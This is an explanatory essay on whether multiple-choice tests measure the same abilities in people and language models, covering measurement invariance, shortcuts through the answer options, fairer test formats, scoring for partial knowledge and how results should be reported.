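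Test theorists study this problem under the name of measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in different groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition. Let X be the responses to the test, ξ the ability behind them and g the group an examinee belongs to. The test is invariant if, for every group and every level of ability y,

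F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of the responses. In other words, if a person and a model have equal ability, knowing which is which doesn't help to predict their answers. An item that measures only θ has to meet the same kind of condition, with the habit s in place of the group.

The simplest model of how ability produces a score is a straight line:

score = α + λ × ability + noise

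Here α is the expected score of someone with no ability, and λ is how much each extra point of ability adds to the score. Suppose an exam has five options per item, and ability is the percentage of items an examinee can answer without seeing the options. People who guess blindly on the rest will score 20 + 0.8 × ability on average. If models get half of the remaining items right by checking the options, they will score 50 + 0.5 × ability. A score of 80 then means an ability of 75 for a person but only 60 for a model.

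This exam ranks people and models correctly within each group, but comparing a person's score with a model's is misleading. The exam also fails a weaker condition called metric invariance, which requires only that λ be the same in both groups, so that a given difference in scores always means the same difference in ability. Here, a 10-point difference in scores means 12.5 points of ability among people and 20 among models.

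Construct-irrelevant variance also depends on the group, because a characteristic that hardly varies in one group may vary widely in another. Skill in reading plain English makes little difference to the chemistry scores of adult native speakers, but it matters once recent immigrants take the test. Similarly, if the answer options add 10 points to every student's score, the students' ranking stays the same. But if the options add anywhere from 0 to 30 points depending on the model, the same exam can rank the models wrongly.

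Studying students and models separately can miss a bias in comparisons between them. If the answer options add exactly 10 points to every student's score and 25 to every model's, they create no irrelevant variance within either group, but any comparison between a student and a model will be off by 15 points.

Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer who raises a model's law score by 10 percentage points gains about 176 correct answers. To gain as many in chemistry, the developer would have to raise that score by 58 points. The overall average thus rewards training on legal texts, though nobody has argued that law is a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry.

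### What happened when models took questionnaires

The clearest failures of invariance come from personality and attitude questionnaires. Many of these include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues, who compared 56 language models with two large samples of people on 29 questionnaires. Correlations between scores on the two kinds of statement ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models, so a model that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Response bias, a tendency to answer the same way whatever the statement, explained 9–16% of the variance in people and 81–90% in models.

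Testers often check whether answers to related questions are consistent, but a model that agrees with everything can look very consistent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work in which models passed such a check although their answers did not group into the personality traits the questionnaire was meant to measure. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. They found that the scores did not match what the models did in realistic tasks, and that some of the correlations were negative.

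An exam with right answers is less vulnerable, because a model can't agree with all five options when it has to pick one. These results show that a test can lose its meaning when models take it, but they don't show that this happens with medical exams. Strict invariance may also be too demanding a standard. *GYROval* notes that researchers dispute the requirement in cross-cultural work, where surveys designed for people often fail it when used to compare populations.

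### Different uses, different supporting evidence

Another reason to judge students and models differently is that people use their scores differently. Raman and colleagues object to option gains because the tasks people want models for don't usually come with options. But patients don't give doctors a list of five diagnoses either, so if the absence of a list counts against a model's score as evidence of diagnostic skill, it should count against a student's score too.

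People and AI systems differ more in what other evidence is available about them. A medical graduate has examined patients under supervision and taken other kinds of exam, and will spend years as a resident before practising alone. The multiple-choice score therefore has to support only part of the claim that the graduate can treat patients. Someone choosing a model from a leaderboard may have only the score to support that claim about the model.

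How much the method matters also depends on the use. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, from human-like performance, which includes making similar errors and being unsure about similar things. They argue that copying human errors may be counterproductive in work with a standard of correctness, such as proving theorems, but that human-likeness matters when a model has to simulate people. An exam board using a model to try out new questions would want it to choose the distractors that tempt students, but a hospital using one for a second opinion would not want it to copy human errors.

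A difference in use does not always count against the model. Item (d) suits a developer who wants a model to pick the better of two summaries. A journalism student who takes the same test will later have to write summaries, so the score is weaker evidence about the student than about the model.

### Coaching students and training models

If developers train a model heavily on multiple-choice questions, critics can reasonably suspect that it has learned the format instead of the subject. Coaching raises the same suspicion about students, but models and students may differ greatly in how much they can learn from practice.

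According to a StatPearls tip, when there are five options, the last one is slightly more often correct. If it is correct 22% of the time instead of 20%, a student who has to guess on 50 questions will gain one mark on average by always marking the last option. A coach can teach only a few rules like this, and students have to remember them under pressure.

A model can pick up many weak clues at once, including ones that no coach has noticed. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question, and it reached high accuracy on several popular benchmarks. The result shows how much the options can reveal about the correct answer, but not that ordinary models answer this way, since they trained this one specifically to do so.

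Some practice with the format makes scores more accurate. USMLE tells candidates to guess when unsure, because a blank counts as a wrong answer. A student who didn't know this would lose marks for a reason unrelated to medicine. A model that knows the answer but doesn't reply with a letter has the same problem. This is Messick's irrelevant difficulty, and a little training removes it. Further practice may teach students or models to use clues to the answer, which adds irrelevant easiness.

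Testers can make comparisons fairer by giving all test-takers the same preparation. The USMLE program publishes sample questions for all its candidates but can't control how much they practise. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have more control over models and can give each one the same additional training on the test task before comparing them. This deals with unequal familiarity, but it doesn't make choosing the right option better evidence that a test-taker could produce the answer without options, because everyone who practises eliminating options may gain marks from it.

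Training on the format is therefore a good reason to check a model's score for reliance on clues in the answer options more thoroughly than a typical student's. The same rule should still apply to both, because a student who had memorised thousands of old questions would deserve the same suspicion.

### The argument for fair play

Complaints about double standards for people and machines are older than language models. In a 1947 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing asked for "fair play" for machines. He observed that when mathematicians blunder while trying out a new technique, we tend to overlook it and give them another chance, whereas "the machine would probably be allowed no mercy". Estrada (2017), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, reads this as an objection to judging machines by a stricter standard than people at the same task, but accepts that different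 standards can sometimes be right, for instance if we expect driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. On this view, a double standard needs a justification, and there may be a good one.

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what an examinee does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability the test is supposed to reveal. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who panics may perform badly despite having it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this distinction to ask when a machine's strange mistake reflects a deep difference from people and when it reflects only a superficial one.

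According to *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), researchers recognize that people can succeed at a task without the underlying competence and can also fail despite having it. With language models, researchers readily suspect the first but seldom the second. Millière and Rathkopf call this anthropocentric bias and describe two forms of it.

Auxiliary oversight is the mistake of assuming that a model that fails a test lacks the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. In one study, people beat language models at handling deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. The same mistake can inflate estimates of how much a model depends on answer options, because the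 model can lose marks to vague questions and strict grading once the options are removed.

Mechanistic chauvinism, the other form, is the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it works differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but fully general method. They argue that this model can add, whereas one that looks up sums in a memorised table can't, because the table fails on new numbers. On this view, competence depends on how general the method is, not on whether people use it.

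It is sensible to judge option checking by how generally the method works, whether a person or an AI system uses it. Substituting numbers into a cubic is a general way to check roots, but picking the longest option fails as soon as a test writer lengthens the distractors. A method that is general for one task can still be useless for another. A model that can only check roots has no way to find one when the question gives no options, and pointing that out is not prejudice against AI.

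People can also make the opposite mistake of overestimating human examinees. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it can make comparisons with machines unfair. The residents whom Heist and colleagues recorded rarely settled on an answer before reading the options, which is a reason not to dismiss a model's diagnosis because "a real doctor would think of the answer first."

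Answer keys can lead to the same mistake. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to judge questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as humour and morality. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random answers. Someone who had never tested people on these benchmarks might think a model that scored 70% was far below human level.

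### Comparing the rules behind right answers

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) judged the methods of people and models by the same criteria. The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must state the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles have no answer options to eliminate, but solvers can still reach the right answer in a way the designers didn't intend.

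In one puzzle, the rule is to keep only the colour in the middle, and one person wrote that rule. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of the numbers the designers happened to assign to the colours.

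The researchers classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect. The table shows the results for models that worked from text and could run code. In an earlier study, the people worked from images.

| | Puzzles solved | Share of correct solutions with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | about 7% |
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
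| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |

By accuracy alone, o3 did slightly better than people. If we count only solutions with an intended rule, o3's score falls to about 55% and people's to about 68%. But the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct solutions, because some were unclear and others didn't answer the question. If all of those rules were unintended, people's score would be 54%, and the gap with o3 would disappear. That is unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the size of the gap uncertain.

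The difference in format is a bigger problem for the comparison. People saw colours rather than numbers, and might have taken the same shortcut if they had seen numbers they could sort. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had taken high scores on the text version as proof that models reason with the intended concepts, and that the models' stated rules undermine this inference whatever people would have done. The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish whether people are less inclined than models to take shortcuts.

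When the models received images instead, accuracy understated how often they identified the intended rule. With code, o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles but stated the rule for 40%. The models often got the grid size wrong, which is the kind of auxiliary problem Millière and Rathkopf describe.

Claude's rule for the middle colour is poor even by a standard that doesn't favour human methods, because it could fail if someone renumbered the colours. An equally strange rule that still worked after the colours were renumbered would deserve full credit if the aim was to solve puzzles, but it would count against a model if the aim was to find out whether models use the same concepts as people.

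### Should models take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving models human tests and develop new ones for AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. In their view, a test developed on people can fail when a model takes it, either because the items relate differently to the trait, as in the example with α and λ, or because the trait does not exist in models in the form that people have it.

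They also worry that a high score can give false assurance of competence. The press widely covered models' results on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, and a judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up. Option checking makes this worry more specific, because choosing among four listed answers doesn't test whether a model would invent a case.

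Sühr and colleagues' argument is convincing against claims that a model has a human trait, such as the clinical reasoning of a good resident. It is less convincing against narrower claims. To claim that a model picks the right diagnosis from lists like these 80% of the time, someone needs a fair sample of items the model hasn't seen before, but not a theory of what clinical reasoning is in a machine. Sühr and colleagues allow for such claims, since they accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models.

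New tests for AI would have their own problems. Test developers try out items on a sample of the population that will take the test, and Sühr and colleagues admit that nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. One leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. It is also unclear whether to treat a model as one individual or as a population, since changing its instructions can make it answer like a different person. Developers of a multiple-choice test for AI would still have to decide whether checking the options is part of the skill being measured.

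### One rule, applied to both

Applying the same standard to people and models means asking the same questions about both, even if the answers differ. The three questions about candidate answers, intended knowledge and the guarantee of a correct option apply to both. Evidence that the ability to choose correct answers is linked to the ability to produce them must also come from examinees like the one who took the test. Such evidence is plentiful for students who have followed an ordinary course but much scarcer for a newly released model. A student's score can therefore count as evidence of the ability to produce answers when an identical score from a model may not.

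Suppose a final-year medical student and a language model each get 80% on 200 new items like item (c), with five diagnoses to choose from.

| Conclusion | Student | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Would get about 80% on similar items | Follows, give or take 6 points | Follows, if its training data didn't include the items |
| Relied on medical knowledge | Likely, and interviews can check it | Needs tests for clues in the options |
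| Could name about 65% of the diagnoses unaided | A reasonable estimate from similar students | Needs a run without options |
| Would notice if the right diagnosis was missing | Needs items with no correct option | Needs items with no correct option |
| Is ready to advise patients | Needs practical exams and supervised work | Needs trials in that work |

The 65% estimate comes from the experiment by Mee and colleagues, in which the students also averaged 80% with options. It is an average across a mixture of medical questions, so it could be too high or too low for diagnoses or for a particular student. For a model, there is no comparable group that could provide an estimate. A model would score 80% if it could produce 75% of the diagnoses and guessed blindly at the rest, but also if it could produce 50% and got three-fifths of the others right by checking the options. Only testing the model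 without options would show which is closer.

Borrowed evidence can also fail for people, such as a student who learned medicine mainly by drilling on old exam papers. The tester should then ask the student to answer without seeing options, as with the model.

The hardest claim to support is that the student and the model are equally good at diagnosis. The student may have missed rare diseases, while the model missed items in which a common disease was a tempting distractor. A clinic that saw many rare diseases would then get very different results from the two. Testers look for such patterns by comparing people and models with the same total score, one item at a time. If the people do much better than the models on an item, it probably doesn't measure the same thing in both groups. This comparison takes many people and many different models, because running one model 500 times only gives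 repeated attempts by the same examinee.

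## Choosing a test format that fits the decision

Once testers have decided what examinees may do with the answer options, they need a format that allows only that. Blocking a use of the options usually increases grading time, reduces the number of usable questions or makes the test less fair between examinees.

### Keeping the options from helping

The college in Kane's example needs students who can solve a cubic when nobody suggests a root, so checking the options of item (a) isn't part of the skill it needs. The college could use free response, reveal the options only after a student has committed to an answer, or show them one at a time.

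In free response, the student gets the equation and an empty box. A program can grade item (a) by substituting whatever number the student writes, and it will accept −3 or 5 as well as 2. Short answers in words are not much harder to grade, now that a language model with the key can match answers to it about as reliably as a person. Long answers are still expensive to grade. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes how researchers considered building a benchmark, ProofRank, from problems that ask for a proof. They used only problems with a final answer because the best language models cost too much as graders, and the cheaper ones were either too inaccurate or biased towards certain models' proofs.

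Switching to free response also removes the questions that make no sense without their options. If most of those questions come from one part of the subject, the new test hardly covers that part. The switch then removes some construct-irrelevant variance but introduces construct underrepresentation.

With late options, a computer shows the equation alone and the student types and locks an answer. The options 1, 2, 4 and 6 appear only after that, and the student makes a final choice. The tester gets separate scores for producing an answer and choosing one from a single sitting. The typed answer has to earn marks, because otherwise a student could type anything, wait for the options and try each one in the equation. Late options are most useful for vague questions. If an examinee types "blood test", their final choice can show which test they had in mind. The tester can then keep the question,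 but the mark shows only that the examinee could choose the right option.

Discrete-option multiple choice shows the options one at a time. The computer displays the question with one option, picked at random, and the examinee judges it right or wrong before seeing another. The item ends when the examinee accepts the correct option, which earns the mark, or makes a mistake by accepting a wrong option or rejecting the correct one. The computer sometimes shows one more option afterwards so that examinees can't tell from the ending whether they were right. Foster and Miller, who introduced the format in 2009, wanted to reduce the effect of test-taking tricks and make questions harder to memorise and pass on.

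| What a student might do on item (a) | Free response | Late options | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute the options into the equation | Blocked | Blocked until the answer is locked | Open |
| Reject three options and take the fourth | Blocked | Open for the final choice | Open only if the key comes last |
| Learn that their own answer isn't listed | Blocked | Open, but too late to change the typed answer | Mostly blocked |

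The one-at-a-time format is no use to the college, because a student who can't factorise can still substitute each number as it appears. The format suits item (b) better, if the test is meant to show that students know Australia's capital. Someone who knows only that Sydney isn't the capital can reject Sydney, but must then judge Canberra without seeing the rest of the list.

Knowing that one option must be correct still helps students at the end of the list. A student who knows that there are four options and has rejected three should always accept the fourth, because it must be correct unless the student has already rejected the right answer and missed the item. A tester could remove this advantage by including some items with no correct option.

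### Trials of the one-at-a-time format

*Fairness Concerns of Discrete Option Multiple Choice Items* (Eckerly, Smith and Sowles, 2018) summarises the early trials. Foster and Miller ran three small experiments with psychology students, two of which compared the format with ordinary multiple choice. Most items were harder when the options appeared one at a time, and students took about 10% less time. Only 40% of the items separated strong students from weak ones better than their ordinary versions did. A later trial with 802 undergraduates gave similar results, but everyone saw the options in the same order.

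Eckerly and colleagues then studied a real exam that an organisation used to certify its staff in information technology. The organisation had switched formats because questions were leaking. The 2,083 people who took the ordinary format answered an average of 54% of the items correctly, while the 635 who took the new format averaged 38%. Of the 60 items the researchers could match across formats, 59 were harder in the new one. The two groups took the exam at different times, so unfamiliarity with the format or less cheating may explain part of the drop.

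The evidence on the order of the options is stronger, because the computer set the order at random for each person. On items with one key, people were right 64% of the time when the key was scheduled first, 48% when it was second, 35% when it was third and 29% when it was last. Someone who sees the key first has to make one correct judgement, while someone who sees it last has to make four, so a person who tosses a coin for each option succeeds half the time in the first case and one time in sixteen in the last. Averaged over the four positions, coin-tossing succeeds 23% of the time, close to the 25% from guessing on an ordinary item. The format therefore does little to reduce the overall effect of guessing, and it makes scores depend partly on the random order of the options.

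The luck of the option order doesn't fully even out over an exam. Eckerly and colleagues estimated that a person of middling ability would score six points higher out of 38 on the easiest set of orders anyone received than on the hardest. For most people the difference was much smaller, but six points could decide whether someone near the pass mark gets a certificate. The researchers advise against using the format until testers have a scoring method that deals with this. They expect that giving everyone the same number of items with the key in each position would reduce the unfairness but not remove it.

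Bolt, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items*, propose a scoring model. Let Ψ be the chance that a person of a given ability handles a single option of an item correctly. The chance of getting the whole item right is then

P(correct) = Ψ^ξ

where the exponent ξ grows with the number of options the person is due to see. If every option were equally hard and errors were independent, ξ would be four times as large with the key last as with the key first. In data from 648 people, the average estimate rose from 0.62 to 1.82, about three times. Scores from such a model give more credit for a correct answer that came after several distractors. They are fairer, but harder to explain to someone who failed.

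The one-at-a-time format seems to have only a small benefit for security. *Does Item Format Affect Test Security?* reports an experiment by Gorney and Wollack in which people could look at study guides before taking a test with both kinds of item. When examinees knew items in advance, the one-at-a-time format had only a slight advantage.

### When checking is the skill

An organisation that wants someone to approve summaries before publication cares about checking, but an ordinary multiple-choice item such as (d) is a weak test of it, because an examinee can reject one summary and accept the other without reading it. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because it could come from trusting a false statement or from doubting a true one, and these are different faults in a checker.

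In a better test, examinees see the document with one summary and judge whether the summary is faithful. NBME's trouble with true-false items suggests that this format works best where a claim is plainly true or false, or where the graders have agreed on a standard and told the examinees what it is.

If several answer options have to appear together, the tester can keep the number of correct ones secret. Bolt and colleagues give the example of a history item that asks which freedoms the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Freedom of the press and freedom of speech are correct, while the right to bear arms and protection from unreasonable searches are not. An examinee who recognises one correct option still has to judge the rest. If any number of the four could be correct, including none, there are 16 possible answers, and rejecting three options gives no evidence about the fourth.

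The wrong candidate answers should be real mistakes, preferably made by the people or systems whose work the examinee will check. A test writer's distractors may be easier or harder to reject than a colleague's honest error. For item (c), a teaching hospital could collect diagnoses its residents proposed for past patients and ask examinees to approve or reject each one.

Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' benchmark of olympiad proofs, has all of these features. Nobody planted the errors, only 37 of the 200 solutions are valid, and the marking model isn't told which. An older benchmark, ProcessBench, uses easier problems and solutions from weaker models. One specialised checking model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench for finding the first error but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify, so its score at catching simple mistakes was a poor predictor of how well it caught subtle ones.

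The results also depend on what the examinee has to report. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 90% when it judged whether a whole solution was valid, but 71% when it had to name the first faulty step. A checker can reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason and still get credit for the verdict. That may not matter to an editor who only needs to know which proofs to send back, but the lower figure is more relevant to a teacher who has to show students their mistakes.

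*AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) scores a model's reasons as well as its verdict on whether a proof is valid. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 65.1 on a scale that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs. It handled only 55.8% of the invalid proofs correctly, which implies about 78% of the valid ones. Models scored considerably higher when only their verdicts counted.

Hard2Verify was still in use in late 2026. In August, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) described it as the hardest public collection of its kind that its researchers knew of. In October, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) used it to compare ways of checking whole solutions without access to a known answer. The researchers chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's reliable ability, and they allowed each method to wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid solutions.

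*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, caught 54% of invalid solutions when it simply read each solution and gave a verdict. Combining 16 such verdicts raised this to 69%, and OSVerify, which divides the work between a proposer and a validator, reached 85%. On a set of solutions to Putnam competition problems, the simple method could stay within the limit only by approving everything, so it caught no invalid solutions, a failure that an overall accuracy figure could easily have hidden.

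These results don't show how the strongest current models would do. Those models may also have been trained on the problems by now, since the competitions date from 2024 and 2025. A method can reject at most one of the 37 valid solutions and stay within the 5% limit, so the comparison rests on very few cases.

More valid solutions would help, but they take a lot of expert time. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per solution. According to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), human grades are hard to replace because no automatic method can check a proof in ordinary language with full reliability, and because the verdict is often partly a matter of judgement.

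### When partial knowledge should count

A teacher may want to give credit to students who know something about a question but can't answer it. Under ordinary scoring, partial knowledge only improves their odds of guessing correctly. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a more direct method in 1953 and tested it with colleagues in 1956. Students cross out every option they believe is wrong. On a four-option question, they gain 1 point for each wrong option they cross out and lose 3 points if they cross out the correct answer.

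| What the student crosses out in item (b) | Score |
|---|---|
| Melbourne, Perth and Sydney | 3 |
| Perth and Sydney | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Canberra, Perth and Sydney | −1 |
| Canberra | −3 |

A student who can rule out two cities gets 2 of the 3 points for certain, instead of an even chance of all or nothing. Someone who crosses out one city blindly has three chances in four of hitting a distractor, so the expected score is

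¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−3) = 0

and blind guessing gains nothing on average. More generally, if a student believes an option is wrong with probability q, crossing it out is worth q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3 points, which is positive only when q is above 75%. A student torn between the last two cities should therefore stop. Crossing out one of them would gain a point half the time and lose three the other half, for an average loss of 1.

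The penalty for crossing out the correct answer is essential. *More "Oust The Incorrect"* examines a milder rule, under which that mistake only reduces the item's score to zero. With four options, a student who knows nothing and crosses out two at random scores 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1 point out of 3.

Elimination scoring also distinguishes misinformation from ignorance. A student who believes the capital is Melbourne, and so crosses out the other three cities, gets −1, while a student who knows nothing and leaves the item blank gets 0. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) analysed six ways of scoring multiple-choice tests and showed that misinformation always leads to a lower expected score than complete ignorance. The crossed-out options also show the teacher which wrong belief to correct.

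Whether this is an improvement depends on what the score is used to claim. Carla and Dan tied at 70% on an ordinary test, although he could produce 60% of the answers and she could produce only 40%. Under elimination scoring, Carla also gets two-thirds of the credit for each remaining item, because she can rule out two of the three wrong options. Her score is 40% + ⅔ × 60% = 80%, while Dan, who knows nothing about the remaining items, gets 60%. This scoring suits a teacher who wants to know how much each has learned. It doesn't suit an employer whose staff will have no options to choose from, because it puts Carla 20 points ahead even though she can produce fewer answers.

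Researchers have tried softer versions. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, used a rule that gives a student who eliminates x distractors out of n options

x / ((n − x)(n − 1))

of a mark. With four options, two correct eliminations earn a third of a mark. That is also what a guess between the remaining two would earn on average on a test that deducts a third of a mark for each wrong answer, so an honest student loses nothing by not guessing. In exams that 683 medical students took in two courses, with five options per question, average scores were about the same as under ordinary marking with deductions, once the researchers allowed for ability. Students left fewer questions blank and expressed doubt between options on 15% to 19% of them.

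Otoyo and Bush (2018), in *Addressing the Shortcomings of Traditional Multiple-Choice Tests*, removed deductions. Students select every option they think might be right, and if the correct answer is among the k options they select, they get 1/k of a mark. This is the mark they would average by guessing among those options, so Carla and Dan would tie at 70% again, but without the luck. When 75 computing students answered the same questions under this rule and as ordinary multiple choice, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.92. The new scores seemed slightly more reliable, though the sample was too small to be sure.

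*A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) is the broadest comparison. The researchers applied seven testing methods to tests in four subject areas, with different people taking each version, and judged the results on six criteria. Examinees used the methods' special features more than the researchers had expected. But abler examinees were on average better judges of how much they knew, and so could benefit more. Which method worked best depended on the subject.

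The finding about self-judgement suggests that elimination scores can depend on boldness as well as knowledge. Suppose two students are each 80% sure that Perth is wrong. Crossing it out gains 0.2 points on average, but only the bolder student does it, so they get different scores despite knowing the same amount about Australia. Otoyo and Bush note that most earlier studies found better reliability when students could select several options. But boldness is a fairly stable trait, so it could make scores more consistent without making them better evidence of knowledge. Elimination scoring therefore seems safer for finding out what a class has misunderstood than for deciding who gets a job.

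### What to report

Someone reading a score needs to know what the examinee was allowed to do with the options. Eckerly and colleagues quote a related requirement from the joint *Standards*. Standard 5.16 calls for documentation that "scores have comparable meaning over alternate sets of test items" when testers rely on certain statistical models. Eckerly and colleagues apply it to the one-at-a-time format by treating each order of the options as a different item. By the same reasoning, anyone who compares a model tested with options to one tested without them should show that the two scores mean the same thing.

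A report should start with the claim, including whether people will supply candidate answers in the target situation. It should then specify how many options the test gave, whether one was sure to be correct, and whether the examinee saw them before working on the question, after committing to an answer, or never. If examinees wrote their own answers, the report should also specify who or what graded them and how many questions the tester dropped because they didn't work without options. If producing and checking answers both matter, each needs its own score.

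Suppose a hospital wants a model to suggest diagnoses and also to review those its doctors make. A useful report might include two results. In the first test, the model was given no answer options and named the right diagnosis in 62% of 200 new cases. In the second, it was given one proposed diagnosis at a time. It approved 90% of the correct diagnoses and rejected 70% of the wrong ones, which were real mistakes by residents.

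The hospital can apply the two checking rates to its own wards. If 10 of every 100 diagnoses there are wrong, the model will approve 81 correct ones and 3 wrong ones, and send back 9 correct ones and 7 wrong ones. Approved diagnoses will be right 96% of the time, up from 90% before the review. If half the diagnoses were wrong, only 75% of the approved ones would be right. The hospital couldn't calculate this from a single accuracy figure if the test had a different share of wrong diagnoses.

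The report also should not average the production and checking scores. This model scores 62% on production and has a balanced accuracy of 80% as a checker, for an average of 71%. A model that named 90% of the diagnoses and checked with a balanced accuracy of 52% would have the same average. It would be much better at suggesting diagnoses, but little better than chance at reviewing the doctors' diagnoses.
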